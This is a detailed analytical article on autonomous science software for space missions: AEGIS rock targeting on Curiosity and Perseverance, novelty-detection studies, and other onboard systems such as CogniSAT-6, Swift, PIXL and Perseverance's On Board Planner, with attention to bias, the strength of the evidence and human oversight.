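When AEGIS runs after a drive, the team usually knows roughly where the rover is heading and what terrain to expect. This time the team knew less, so it relied more on AEGIS to measure distances, check for the sun and the rover's own body, and find a rock at all. The obvious alternative was to fire the laser blind.

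Schwenzer found the session tense and rewarding, but wrote that everyone prefers routine days. AEGIS let the team make useful laser observations until team members could choose targets again.

### A few finds among almost 900 targets

JPL's project page lists three discoveries from a total of 889 targets on the two rovers. Among that many rocks, a few will probably contain record amounts of some substance.

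The chlorine record gives a rough idea of how easily this could happen. By sol 1612, ChemCam had fired about 430,000 shots, or about 1,500 targets at 290 shots each. AEGIS had picked perhaps 50 of those targets, or 3%. If every target were equally likely to hold the record for a given element, the chance that AEGIS had picked the record holder would be 3%. But ChemCam measures many elements. For ten elements with independent records, the chance that AEGIS had picked at least one record holder would be better than one in four.

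AEGIS picked two of the six silica-rich targets, but it also picked a large share of all SuperCam targets while the rover was driving. These numbers are too small to tell whether AEGIS was better or worse than people at finding silica.

The cases were also selected because something interesting happened. A fair test would require listing every AEGIS target, deciding in advance what counts as a discovery, and comparing the discovery rate with the rate for targets picked by people or by blind aim. Like the hit rates, a list of successes leaves out any promising rocks that AEGIS passed over. The finds still show that unplanned measurements can reveal something new, and the return to Chebeague Island shows that the team can sometimes act on such a measurement before the rover leaves the area.

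### How AEGIS's picks change the team's

Scientists take AEGIS's targets into account when they choose their own. Francis and Estlin describe a site with three kinds of rock within reach. If AEGIS has already measured one, the scientists can spend their limited time on the other two. Its data has also often led them to follow up on interesting chemistry and has helped them interpret other features in the pictures.

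If the AEGIS result looks ordinary, the scientists turn to other kinds of rock, which makes the survey more varied. If it looks unusual, they may take more measurements of similar rock nearby. AEGIS's choice of target therefore affects what the team measures in the next plan, even if the scientists disagree with that choice.

*AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2017) reported that AEGIS influenced the scientists' strategy in its first year on Curiosity. On Perseverance, the team regularly discusses AEGIS targets at science meetings. Francis and colleagues write that newer features let people react to the results more quickly and make "beneficial" changes to their own choices. They do not say how often this happens or what the team would otherwise have measured.

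AEGIS ranks targets by how extreme their features are, so the rock it measures may be the brightest and largest of its kind in view. If the scientists then treat that kind of rock as covered and move on to others, they are relying on a measurement that may not represent the duller examples.

### Does the survey lean towards bright outcrop?

The default settings could bias the whole survey. Suppose a site has equal amounts of pale and dark rock, AEGIS always picks pale rock, and people divide their picks evenly between the two. If AEGIS picks a fifth of the targets, 60% of the measured rocks will be pale. If it picks half, as it did on Perseverance's drive from Bunsen Peak to Bright Angel, 75% will be pale.

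Brightness can be related to chemistry, as the silica case shows, so measuring too many pale rocks could distort estimates of the crater's composition. This bias would matter most in studies of how much the rocks vary, which Francis and Estlin say have benefited from the extra AEGIS targets.

People still choose most targets and can change the settings in every plan. They can also compensate for AEGIS's choices with their own. In the example above, if AEGIS picked half the targets and people chose only dark rock for the other half, the survey would be balanced again.

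This reply is fairly convincing for Curiosity, where people have generally chosen more of the targets. It is weaker for Perseverance's long drives, because in some of those plans AEGIS picked every laser target, so there were no human picks to balance its own. Changing the profile also corrects a bias only if someone notices the bias first, and the Perseverance team has kept one profile for long periods.

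Planners sometimes expect a poor result. For sol 1636, when Curiosity was among the dunes, they noted that an AEGIS observation was "likely to hit sand", as quoted in Leonard David's *Curiosity Mars Rover Views Bagnold Dunes, Observation of Vera Rubin Ridge*. The team ran it anyway, presumably because measuring sand was better than no measurement.

The bias towards outcrop suited Curiosity's survey, which was meant to measure the same kind of bedrock at each stop. People choosing targets from the pictures also picked plenty of bedrock. The bias becomes a problem when someone uses the same measurements to estimate how common each kind of rock is, or how varied the rocks are.

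Scientists could check for it without new observations. The names of SuperCam targets chosen by AEGIS include "AEGIS" and the sol number, so anyone can separate them from the targets chosen by people and compare the chemistry of the two groups along the same stretch of ground. Francis and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

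## Experiments on stored images that test what fixed criteria miss

AEGIS uses a fixed target signature that people wrote before the rover reached the scene, so it can pass over a rock that nobody thought to ask for. Researchers can't tell from operating records how often this happens, but they can get some idea from stored images. Curiosity sends home each picture AEGIS searched, along with the outlines of the candidates, so researchers can rank the same candidates by a different rule and compare the top choices.

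### How to measure whether a rock is unusual

In *Novelty-Driven Onboard Targeting for Mars Rovers*, Wagstaff, Francis and colleagues (2020) tested novelty ranking, which favours rocks that differ from those the rover has already seen. They collected 6,005 candidate targets that Rockster, AEGIS's rock finder, had outlined between sols 1343 and 2578 (May 2016 to November 2019), leaving out any smaller than 100 pixels.

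A novelty method needs a list of numbers describing each rock, and the experiments used three kinds. The first was the raw brightness of all 4,096 pixels in a small square picture of the rock. The second was seven brightness statistics, such as the average and spread. The third was nine features that AEGIS already calculates, two for brightness and seven for size, shape and orientation.

The method that did best, Isolation Forest, measures how easily random cuts separate a rock from the others. It picks a feature at random, then a random threshold, and splits the rocks into those above and those below. It keeps splitting until the rock is alone. Suppose most rocks have a brightness between 80 and 120 and one has 200. A random threshold between 80 and 200 has a two in three chance of landing in the gap, so one cut on brightness will often isolate the bright rock, while an ordinary rock needs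 many cuts. The score is the average number of cuts, h, over 100 random trees:

s(x) = (h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₀₀(x)) / 100

A low score means a novel rock. In the other methods, a high score does.

Reconstruction error measures how badly a compact summary of earlier rocks reproduces a new one:

s(x) = ‖x − (UUᵀ(x − μ) + μ)‖

Here x is the new rock's list of numbers, μ is the average of the earlier rocks, and U holds the main patterns of variation among them. The part in the outer brackets is the closest match the summary can produce. Suppose earlier rocks averaged 4 units wide and 4 tall, and the summary keeps only one pattern, that width and height rise together. It reproduces a rock 6 wide and 2 tall as 4 by 4, an error of 2.8. But it reproduces a 20 by 20 boulder perfectly, so the boulder scores zero even if it is far larger than any earlier rock. Two of the tested methods, PCA (principal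 component analysis) and DEMUD, use this error. DEMUD also updates its summary after each choice, so its second pick is less likely to resemble its first.

The RX distance, named after its inventors Reed and Xiaoli, measures how far a rock lies from the average, relative to the usual spread:

s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Σ records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. If earlier rocks had an average brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, a rock at 130 is three standard deviations away. If brightness varies independently of the other features, this adds 3², or 9, to the rock's score. RX would give the 20-by-20 boulder a high score.

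A variant called Local RX compares each pixel with a ring of pixels around it and averages the results over the picture of the rock. It needs no record of earlier rocks, and it is good at finding small features such as thin, bright veins.

### The test on 28 sols

Raymond Francis, the lead engineer for AEGIS on Curiosity and a co-author of the study, marked 108 of the candidates as novel. He chose rocks that the science team might have found novel or interesting and that had not appeared in navigation-camera images on earlier sols. His choices, all from sols 1343 to 1703, included plate-like layers, pale veins, unusual dark material and rough textures.

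The marked rocks came from 28 sols. For each sol, the methods that needed a record of earlier rocks used the candidates from all previous sols back to sol 1343, then ranked the new ones. A method earned a point for each marked rock among its top two, since AEGIS usually measures only one or two targets after a drive. The highest possible score was 54, presumably because two scenes contained only one marked rock.

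| Method | Raw pixels | Brightness statistics | AEGIS's brightness and shape features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation Forest | 27 | 23 | 34 |
| Local RX | 33 | Not possible | Not possible |
| DEMUD | 32 | 29 | 26 |
| PCA | 32 | 25 | 31 |
| RX | Not tested | 21 | 32 |

Isolation Forest's best score of 34 is 63% of the maximum. AEGIS scored 23, or 43%, and random choice averaged 14.5, or 27%.

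The result supports the objection, though AEGIS did clearly better than chance. What it is set to favor sometimes coincides with what is new. On sol 1400, for example, AEGIS chose the marked rock, which was notably pale bedrock. But AEGIS and the best version of Isolation Forest agreed on only 15 of their 56 picks, so adding a novelty pick to an AEGIS run would usually mean measuring a different rock.

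### How far to trust the 63%

The 63% comes from the best of twelve combinations of method and features, chosen after all twelve had been scored. The average of the twelve is about 29, or 53%. Ten beat AEGIS, one tied and one did worse. Novelty ranking therefore probably finds more of the marked rocks than AEGIS, but by a smaller margin than the best score suggests. With so few scenes, the differences between 32, 33 and 34 are not meaningful.

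The ranking of the methods also changes between papers. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Methodologies for Novelty-based Target Selection* covers the same sols, with 6,630 candidates, and appears to be an earlier stage of the work. In its first three scenarios, Local RX ranked first, followed by DEMUD and AEGIS. Isolation Forest, which ranked first in the later work, was not among the leaders.

The PCA and DEMUD scores in the middle column of the table look odd. Wagstaff and colleagues report that both methods summarised the seven brightness statistics with seven patterns. By the formula, seven patterns should reproduce every rock's statistics exactly, leaving no error to rank by. Either the reported number of patterns is a misprint or the two scores reflect little more than rounding error.

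The labels are a bigger concern. Francis made them alone, so nobody knows how far another geologist would have agreed. He had worked on both AEGIS and the novelty study, which makes it hard to tell which way any bias would run. The labels also seem to mix novelty with scientific interest. Francis marked plate-like layers as novel on sol 1683 and again on sol 1685, when the rover had already photographed them.

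The choice of scenes helped every method. Random picks hit a marked rock about a quarter of the time, so roughly a quarter of the candidates in a typical test scene counted as novel. In most scenes the share is probably smaller. By 7 April 2017, or about sol 1659, AEGIS had chosen its own targets on Curiosity about 52 times. Only 15 of the test's 28 sols fall in that period, so if Francis checked all those images, most of the runs had no novel targets. A plain novelty ranking would still have put some rock first in each run without a novel target, and the test didn't measure the effect of such picks.

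The comparison is also not quite fair to AEGIS. Its designers built it to find what the scientists asked for, and a pick that counts as a miss here may have been exactly what they requested. The study doesn't include the reverse comparison, how often Isolation Forest would have hit the preferred bedrock, so the team can't tell how much of AEGIS's hit rate it would give up for the extra novel rocks.

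No rover fired a laser at the novelty picks, so it is also unknown whether unusual-looking rocks have unusual chemistry. AEGIS's unexpected finds suggest that the two are only weakly related. Its target rich in phosphorus, manganese and iron came from sol 1662, which is not among the 28 sols, so if the collection included that scene, Francis saw nothing novel in it. ChemCam made its record chlorine reading on sol 1612, which is among the 28, but Wagstaff and colleagues don't say whether the marked rock was the one with the chlorine.

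A larger study could fix most of these problems, but Horton, Kerner and colleagues (2021) point out in *Integrating Novelty Detection Capabilities with MSL Mastcam Operations to Enhance Data Analysis* that nobody can assemble a test set of undiscovered novelties. Stored images can show how often software misses something that a person recognised later, but if a rock also looked ordinary to Francis, the test counts it as ordinary.

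### Errors and shadows also look unusual

Some of the unmarked rocks that novelty methods picked were outlining errors. On sol 1400, several methods chose candidates in which Rockster had merged two or more rocks into one outline. Novelty methods rank merged outlines highly because their sizes and shapes are unusual. AEGIS's usual ranking is less prone to this error because it ranks a bad outline first only if it also happens to be bright or large.

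On sol 1685, some methods picked a slab with the same plate-like layers as the marked rocks, but it was farther away and partly covered in sand, so the laser would probably have hit the sand. The novelty score doesn't include that risk, which a geologist considers almost without thinking.

Horton and colleagues got worse results in a trial on the ground, where they used RX to score about 900 image sequences from Mastcam. Mastcam is the pair of colour cameras on Curiosity's mast, and it can photograph a scene through a series of filters. The highest-scoring pixels usually showed the rover. Shadows also scored highly, because they move between exposures and leave rainbow colours in the combined image. The method also picked out a faint ring of bright dust around one rock that was almost invisible in the ordinary colour image, so it can find things people would overlook. An onboard version would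 mask out the rover's body, as AEGIS already does, but shadows would be harder to remove.

### Veins at Garden City and two meteorites

In *Novelty-Driven Onboard Target Selection in Grayscale and Color Mars Rover Images* (2021), Kerner, Wagstaff and colleagues used images that AEGIS had never searched but that people knew contained something unusual. For each scene, they compared a greyscale navigation-camera image with a colour Mastcam image, describing each rock by its raw pixels.

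The first scene was Garden City, where prominent mineral veins run through the bedrock. All the novelty methods except Isolation Forest chose similar targets on the veins, in both grey and colour images. Isolation Forest had also done worst with raw pixels in the 2020 test, which suggests that its failure here was due more to the features than to the method.

The second scene contained two dark meteorites, Lebanon and Littleton. No method picked either of them in the grey image from sol 637, but every pick in the colour image from sol 640 was on a meteorite.

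Rockster had not outlined the two meteorites in the grey image, so they were never candidates for ranking. AEGIS would have missed them even if the scientists had asked for dark, smooth rocks, which makes this a different failure from the one in the objection. Kerner and colleagues note that people also find the meteorites hard to see in that image.

Colour may therefore help more than a new ranking, at least for some targets. Perseverance's navigation cameras already take colour pictures, according to Francis and colleagues. But the comparison probably overstates the benefit of colour, because Mastcam took its picture three sols later, presumably because the team had spotted the meteorites and pointed the camera at them. A picture taken straight after a drive would not have framed them so well. Two scenes with famous finds are also only illustrations and don't show how often a method works.

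### Learned methods since 2025

Most newer studies also use stored data. *VAD4Space* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) tested seven methods that learn what typical ground looks like and flag anything that differs. The methods were trained on 9,302 small Mastcam tiles of typical geology, then tested on 426 typical and 430 novel ones. The best, PatchCore, had a 0.81 chance of ranking a randomly chosen novel tile above a randomly chosen typical one, compared with 0.705 for an older neural network and 0.5 for guessing.

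That is progress on the benchmark, but the benchmark differs from the task AEGIS faces. The novel tiles include drill holes and piles of drilled powder, which the rover made. When only 5% of the test tiles were novel, PatchCore's average precision was 0.16, so most of the tiles it flagged would have been ordinary. PatchCore also takes up 17.4 megabytes, slightly more than AEGIS is allowed to use on Curiosity, though some of the other methods would fit.

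PatchCore stores samples of typical ground and scores a new tile by its distance from the nearest one. When Genilotti and colleagues let novel examples make up 5% of the training tiles, PatchCore's detection score fell from 0.80 to 0.40, which is worse than guessing. Once a few meteorites are among the stored samples, a new meteorite closely matches them and is rated as typical. The detection score of another method, PaDiM, barely changed. The size of PatchCore's drop may be partly due to chance, since a 5% share of the test set is only about 22 novel tiles.

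Baydemir (2025), in *ARTPS*, proposes a "curiosity score" that adds up measures such as known scientific value, anomaly and roughness, with weights learned from data. The score has the same form as AEGIS's weighted sum, with novelty as one of the features. Baydemir reports a score of 0.894 on stored rover images, against 0.723 to 0.856 for three alternatives. The comparison is weak evidence because the alternatives are unnamed.

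*MANTLE* (2026) describes a neural network that would stay fixed on board while operators on Earth could upload small modules for particular tasks, such as recognising a kind of science target. This would make the criteria easier to change, but someone would still have to think of a target before the software could look for it.

Noe Dobrea, Banks and colleagues (2025), in *Rover Science Autonomy in Planetary Exploration*, tested a different approach with a real rover at field sites in Arizona and Utah. Scientists gave the rover a list of possible geological origins for the rocks, and it drove to places where several were still plausible. Fixed criteria still caused a problem in the first year, when the table linking minerals to origins contained too few minerals and the team had to extend it. But this system has a way to report such gaps. If an observation fits none of the listed origins,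 the rover refers it to the scientists, who revise the list.

### What has flown

*Cloud Filtering and Novelty Detection using Onboard Machine Learning* (Wagstaff, Altinok and colleagues, 2017) describes a novelty detection program that ran in orbit and scored each pixel by how much it stood out from its surroundings. On the small satellite IPEX, where it ran between 2013 and 2015, it picked out small lakes in Tibet without any training. On EO-1, it produced 19 results between November 2016 and March 2017, giving high scores to mountains, streambeds, buildings and the edges of clouds. Each run took 160 minutes on average. The paper does not report that EO-1 took any follow-up image because of a result, so the flights tested whether the program could run, not whether its choices were worth acting on.

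On Mars, PIXL, an X-ray instrument on Perseverance's arm, takes longer measurements at points where its readings meet set conditions, some of which are thresholds from machine learning. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* notes that the mission supplies these rules. People pick the rock before PIXL chooses which points on it to measure for longer.

As far as published accounts show, no rover has used a novelty ranking or a learned detector to choose its laser targets. NASA JPL's description of AEGIS from 2026 still lists Rockster and a profile that operators adjust, and the planned improvements give operators more settings. (Generative AI did plan a drive for Perseverance in December 2025, as NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports, but it chose a route, not something to measure.)

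Computing power may not be the main obstacle. In 2020, Wagstaff and colleagues had not yet measured how much time and memory their methods would need on a rover. But the best method used nine numbers per rock that AEGIS already calculates, so running it should take far less computation than finding the rocks.

### What people would still decide

With novelty ranking, people on the ground no longer specify the kind of rock they want. This loosens the first limit on the software, that its criteria are set beforehand, but the team still makes three decisions.

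The choice of features affects the results. The same Isolation Forest scored 23 with brightness statistics and 34 with AEGIS's features. Software that measures only shape and grey levels cannot pick out a rock for its unusual colour, so the team's choice of features still builds in assumptions about what might matter.

What counts as new also depends on which earlier images the software compares against. Wagstaff and colleagues started their comparison set at sol 1343, so a kind of rock that Curiosity had passed many times in its first three and a half years could still count as new. Kerner and colleagues sometimes used only the last 20 sols or so, so a kind of rock counts as new again after a few weeks' absence. That might suit a team studying how the ground changes, but not one looking for things never seen on Mars. If each meteorite is added to the set, the second scores lower than the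 first, which may or may not be what the scientists want.

The team also decides how many observations to give to novel targets. Wagstaff and colleagues suggest observing two targets after each drive, one chosen by the scientists' criteria and one for its novelty. If there is time for only one, planners could set a novelty threshold that a rock must meet to replace the usual choice. The threshold seems better for most drives, since most scenes probably contain nothing novel.

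Wronkiewicz, Doran and colleagues (2025), in *A Flight-Ready Software Platform for Deploying Science Autonomy Onboard Spacecraft*, make this share an explicit setting. Their software, SYNOPSIS, decides which data to send home first rather than where to aim, and they have tested it in simulations with stored ChemCam data. It gives each item a utility, then marks it down if it resembles something already sent or already chosen. The formula simplifies to:

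value = utility × (1 − α × similarity)

The ground team sets α between 0 and 1. With invented values for two spectra, the setting changes which one goes first:

| Spectrum | Utility | Similarity | Value at α = 0 | Value at α = 0.5 | Value at α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

In the ChemCam simulation, utility was the amount of manganese. The formula multiplies by utility, so a spectrum with a utility of zero scores zero however unusual the rest of its chemistry is. The software can therefore rank a discovery that nobody thought to ask for last, even at the setting that most favours variety. Wagstaff and colleagues propose giving novelty its own target, which avoids this problem.

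Novelty ranking would also make AEGIS's choices harder to predict and check. The team now knows before a drive what kind of rock will rank highest. A novelty score depends on every rock in the comparison set, which grows as the rover drives, and Isolation Forest adds random cuts. To reproduce a choice on Earth, engineers would need the comparison set from that day and the same random trees, in addition to the picture and settings they need now.

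## Flight records of other software that chooses where or when to observe

AEGIS and ASE both worked with criteria set on the ground, a short list of permitted actions and a later review by people. Four other systems have flown with a similar arrangement, although they make quite different choices:

| System | Criterion set on the ground | What the software can do | What people see afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
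| Dynamic targeting on CogniSAT-6, a small Earth satellite | Least cloud in the view ahead | Roll the satellite to an angle from a stored table | The final image, and the look-ahead picture if the satellite sends it |
| Swift, a space telescope | A merit score higher than the current target's | Turn towards a new burst of gamma rays | An immediate alert, then the observations |
| Adaptive sampling by PIXL, an X-ray instrument on Perseverance | Readings that match a rule about composition | Measure the same point for longer | Readings from every point in the scan |
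| Perseverance's On Board Planner | Time windows, battery limits and links between activities | Start, delay or drop activities, heat equipment, and put the rover to sleep or wake it | A summary of each schedule, and the results of the activities |

Most of the evidence again comes from the developers. Steve Chien, who helped build ASE, leads the dynamic targeting project, and Daniel Gaines and Raymond Francis of the AEGIS team also work on the On Board Planner.

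### CogniSAT-6 looks ahead for a gap in the clouds

After ASE analysed an image, EO-1 had to wait for a later pass to take another. Dynamic targeting makes the choice within a single pass. Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6*, describe how it works on a satellite that JPL's partners Ubotica and Open Cosmos fly at an altitude of 500 kilometres. CogniSAT-6 has only one camera, so it has to look ahead and then turn the same camera back towards the ground below:

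1. The satellite tilts forward by 40 to 50 degrees and photographs ground that it will pass over 60 to 90 seconds later.
2. A neural network marks the clouds in this picture while the satellite is already turning back.
3. The software averages the cloud along the direction of flight, which leaves one value for each column across the picture.
4. It adds up the values in a window as wide as the final image, and finds the position with the lowest total.
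5. It looks up the matching sideways roll in a table calculated on the ground, and the satellite takes the final image.

Suppose the picture has seven columns with cloud values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, and the final image is three columns wide. The five windows add up to 2.0, 1.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.8, so the software picks the middle one. No step rejects a scene, so if cloud covers everything, the software still picks the least cloudy part, much as AEGIS picks a mediocre rock when nothing better passes its filters.

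The calculation has to finish within six seconds. Turning the satellite takes about 60 to 70 seconds, and the Earth rotates in the meantime. Near the equator the ground moves up to 42 kilometres in 90 seconds, so the team builds a correction into the table of angles.

The first flights also showed that the camera's colour bands did not line up at the steep 50-degree viewing angle, because the camera reads them out one after another. This caused errors in the early cloud detectors, so the team switched to one that needs only a single broad band.

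The team flew the software from July to September 2025 and had completed eight tests by 29 August. Chien and colleagues call the demonstration successful, but they do not report how much clearer the chosen views were than the views straight down. The look-ahead pictures would allow a fair comparison because they show the cloud in both places, but eight tests would be too few for a reliable success rate.

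This first campaign only avoided clouds, and NASA describes searching for events such as fires as a later step. The same method could then point a camera at a volcanic plume instead of a gap in the clouds. *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (2025) reports large gains for plumes when the classifiers were good, but notes that few spacecraft carry sensors that can turn quickly enough.

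With a separate look-ahead sensor, the satellite would no longer have to swing its main camera back and forth. Japan's GOSAT-2 satellite already has one, a visible-light camera that helps its greenhouse-gas instrument avoid clouds. *Dynamic Targeting of Satellite Observations Using Supplemental Geostationary Satellite Data* (2026) describes another option, which is to use data from geostationary satellites. These stay above one part of the Earth and can watch the clouds there continuously.

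### Swift and the merit score

Swift had to react about as quickly, but to events that nobody could predict. NASA launched it in 2004 to study gamma-ray bursts, which are among the most powerful explosions in the universe. The gamma rays typically last from a fraction of a second to a few minutes, and the afterglow fades quickly. One of Swift's three telescopes monitored a large part of the sky for bursts. The other two, one for X-rays and one for ultraviolet and visible light, had narrow fields of view, so Swift had to point them at the burst.

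When Swift's wide-field telescope detected a burst, onboard software worked out its position and gave it a merit score. People had set the scoring rules and assigned a merit value to each planned observation. If the burst scored higher than the current target, and the sun, moon and Earth were out of the way, Swift interrupted its observation and turned to the burst, usually within a minute or two.

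The software therefore scored the new target against the observation it would displace. Planners could protect an important observation by giving it a high value beforehand. The software could not account for an observation becoming more important after the last upload, for example because another telescope had just found something in the same place.

People learned of a detection almost immediately. Xinhua's *NASA's Swift Observatory to re-enter Earth's atmosphere* (2026) notes that Swift alerted other facilities so that they could coordinate follow-up observations. Astronomers could often check with another instrument whether the source was real, which nobody can do for a rock that Curiosity has left behind. Missing a burst was worse than a false alarm, because the first minutes of an afterglow can't be observed later, while a false alarm usually wasted only some observing time. This suggests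 that a fairly low threshold for turning toward a possible burst made sense.

AiSeek's *Swift Ends Science Operations After More Than 22 Years in Orbit* (2026), an automated news summary, gives a total of more than 2,000 detected bursts, or about one every four days. This count doesn't show how often Swift turned, how often it turned towards a false alarm or how many planned observations it cut short.

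Katalyst Space launched a servicing craft to raise Swift's orbit, but Jewett (2026), in *Katalyst Link Mission is Unable to Rescue NASA Swift Observatory*, reported in August that the craft could not complete the job. NASA announced the end of science operations on 23 October, and the telescope re-entered the atmosphere on 4 November, according to Smith (2026), in *Farewell Swift*. The mission was planned to last two years and ran for more than two decades.

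### PIXL spends longer on selected points

PIXL makes a much smaller choice, which is whether to spend longer on a single point of a rock. It moves a narrow X-ray beam point by point across a patch about the size of a postage stamp, and the X-rays that come back reveal which elements are present. If the first reading at a point meets one of the mission's conditions, PIXL keeps measuring there.

X-rays arrive at random, so a longer measurement reduces the relative error. If an element produces an average of 100 counts in ten seconds, the count will typically vary by about 10, or 10%. In 40 seconds it produces an average of 400 counts with a typical variation of 20, or 5%, so quadrupling the time halves the relative error. Measuring every point for that long would make the scan four times as long, so PIXL does it only where the extra precision is likely to matter.

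The rules can still miss an unusual grain that nobody thought to describe. But PIXL takes a short reading at every point, so scientists can find the grain later in the full scan, though its data will be noisier than they would like. If AEGIS passes over a rock, scientists have only a picture of it.

*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) lists PIXL's adaptive sampling with AEGIS, the self-driving system and the On Board Planner as autonomous software on Perseverance, but gives no count of the choices adaptive sampling made. A useful measure would be the share of its extra measuring time that went to points scientists later wanted measured longer.

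### How the On Board Planner schedules a sol

For more than two years after landing, Perseverance carried out activities at times people had fixed in advance. Planners added generous margins because they could not easily predict how long each activity would take or how much heating the equipment would need. If a drive finished early, the rover often sat idle until the next activity was due. On 5 October 2023, the mission began using the On Board Planner (OBP) to set these times.

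OBP uses the battery state, temperatures and progress of the plan to work out when each activity can run. CASPER did a similar job on EO-1, a far simpler machine than Perseverance. OBP also schedules the rover's sleep, because staying awake uses more energy than the rover's power source supplies.

*The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) describes the scheduling method of the onboard planner (OBP) as greedy. OBP schedules one activity at a time. It starts with the period in which people have allowed the activity to begin, then removes any times when there would be too little power, the activity would clash with another, or something it depends on would not have finished. It picks a good time from what is left and goes on to the next activity. It does not backtrack, so it never moves an earlier activity to make room for a later one.

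This saves a lot of computing, but OBP can miss a schedule that would have worked. Suppose a two-hour atmospheric measurement can start at any time between 10:00 and 14:00, a one-hour imaging session has to start between 10:00 and 10:30, and the two cannot overlap. If OBP places the measurement first, at 10:00, the imaging no longer fits, whereas both fit if it places the imaging first, at 10:00, and then the measurement at 11:00. The order in which OBP places activities can therefore determine whether one of them runs, and people on the ground need to know that order when they write the plan.

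OBP makes a new schedule only when certain events occur: a plan starts, the rover wakes up, an activity fails or is cancelled, or an activity ends much earlier or later than expected. A timer also triggers a check about once an hour while the rover is awake.

Between these events, a simpler program checks the schedule about once a second. It can start the next activity early if the rover is idle, or delay an activity that isn't ready. It cancels the activity if the delay grows too long. Small deviations therefore don't require a new schedule.

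The designers had good reason to save computing time, because Perseverance's main processor runs at 133 megahertz and OBP shares it with about 90 other tasks. In OBP's first year, each round of scheduling took six seconds on average. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports between 5 and 55 rounds per sol, with an average of about 16.

### What OBP cannot change

OBP starts command sequences that people have written, as the rover already did, and it cannot invent an activity or choose a rock. It does not control when the rover communicates with Earth, and other software checks that its schedule leaves those times free. The protections against human command errors also apply to OBP, and the team added monitors for the battery and for faults in the plan.

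OBP decides when activities run and, in some cases, whether they run at all. Planners can mark some activities as optional, and OBP runs these only if there is enough time and energy. If an optional activity is a measurement, OBP is deciding whether the rover makes it. This is a limited form of science autonomy, because the decision depends on resources and not on what the measurement might find.

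After each sol, the team can view a summary of the schedule and the state of every activity. Engineers can also rerun the scheduling code on Earth with the rover's recorded starting conditions and follow each step, which gives them a fuller explanation than CASPER's short log packets did. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) explains that the ground scheduler shares its core algorithm with the onboard one, so the team can also predict how OBP is likely to handle a plan before sending it.

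### How the team came to trust OBP

Development began in 2016, seven years before OBP took over. The developers worked out how the running time would grow with the number of activities and proved that the scheduler would always finish. They replaced one calculation with a table lookup, partly because the original was harder to guarantee. They also considered letting OBP adjust how far ahead it commits to its schedule, but decided the gain did not justify the extra code and testing.

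Formal testing started in October 2021, while the rover still ran its activities at fixed times. The team had records from about 500 sols of these operations, including hundreds of plans the rover had carried out, with real durations, temperatures and battery levels. The team converted these into OBP plans and ran them in simulation. Reich and Chien say the team dropped a planned campaign of randomised tests because the real data served the purpose better, but that such tests would have been critical if OBP had taken control at landing. A new mission without such records could not use this approach.

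The main part of the campaign tested one capability at a time, such as heating or waking up, because a rover's day can unfold in too many ways to test them all. It had 182 test cases and led to 59 problem reports about OBP. Most runs used simulated hardware, and the last stages used JPL's full-size test rover.

Perseverance then ran OBP in three short trials, which the team called "toe-dips", between May and July 2023. To prepare, more than 150 staff took a training course with over ten hours of material, and scientists practised with the new kind of plan every week from February to May.

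Reich and Chien report that the team had recorded six anomalies with OBP in flight by February 2025. Gaines counts five that involved flaws in OBP's own software over roughly the same period, and says the mission lost an activity in two incidents. In one, OBP failed to schedule the activity, although its software was not the only cause. In the other, a plan reached the rover by an unusual route through an orbiter, and OBP rejected the file because it handled that case incorrectly.

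The team used OBP again in the next plan despite these problems. Up to September 2025, the mission had gone back to the old method only around solar conjunction, when the sun comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts communication. This is good evidence that the operators found OBP reliable enough to keep using, but weaker evidence that its schedules were close to the best possible ones.

### A productivity gain of more than 10%

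By 25 September 2025, OBP had run 384 plans over 656 sols, and these included nearly 11,900 activities that people had requested. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, write that OBP has significantly reduced the rover's idle time. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) cites a paper on the system and reports that science productivity rose by more than 10%.

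Two earlier figures make a gain of that size believable. Gaines estimates that OBP added nearly 800 metres of driving in its first year, including 75 metres on one drive. Perseverance drove about 13 kilometres in its first 429 sols under OBP, so at a steady pace the extra distance would be around 8%. Chien reports that optional activities added about 7.7% to the planned ones over more than 300 sols. These percentages measure different things, so they can't be added.

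The rover successfully ran 96% of the optional activities, which suggests that planners were still cautious and that it could perhaps have managed a few more. Chien describes the analysis as informal and considers it a more valuable benefit that the rover ends a sol with more energy and needs fewer sols just to recharge. This benefit is harder to measure because nobody can run the same weeks again without OBP.

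Some data also improved in quality. SHERLOC, a spectrometer on the rover's arm, works best within a certain temperature range. Under the old method, planners often started heating it too early as a precaution, and it was past its ideal temperature by the time it took a measurement. OBP can start the heating later or the measurement earlier.

Chien also lists discoveries made while OBP was in control. On sol 1215, Perseverance sampled Cheyava Falls, a rock with possible signs of ancient life. OBP managed the timing that day but had no part in recognising that the rock was interesting, so the sample is evidence only that OBP can carry out a demanding plan.

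### When one observation takes time or energy from another

AEGIS runs in a slot that people have reserved, so a poor choice seldom affects the rest of the plan. The other systems have more freedom to use time or energy that another observation may need.

OBP saves time by removing margins, but those margins also protected later activities. In Chien's example, a rover takes images before a drive that has to start by a deadline. If the imaging runs long, OBP can use up the flexibility in the drive's start time, and further delays could make the drive miss its deadline. Planners can prevent this by setting a cutoff for the imaging, but the rover may then lose some images, so they have to decide in advance which loss they would accept.

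A delay can also change the quality of an observation. AEGIS has trouble with shadows, which will be longer if OBP moves AEGIS's source image to later in the afternoon. The schedule would still be valid because the image would be within its permitted period, but AEGIS might choose a worse rock. Planners could narrow that period, but OBP would then have less room to save time.

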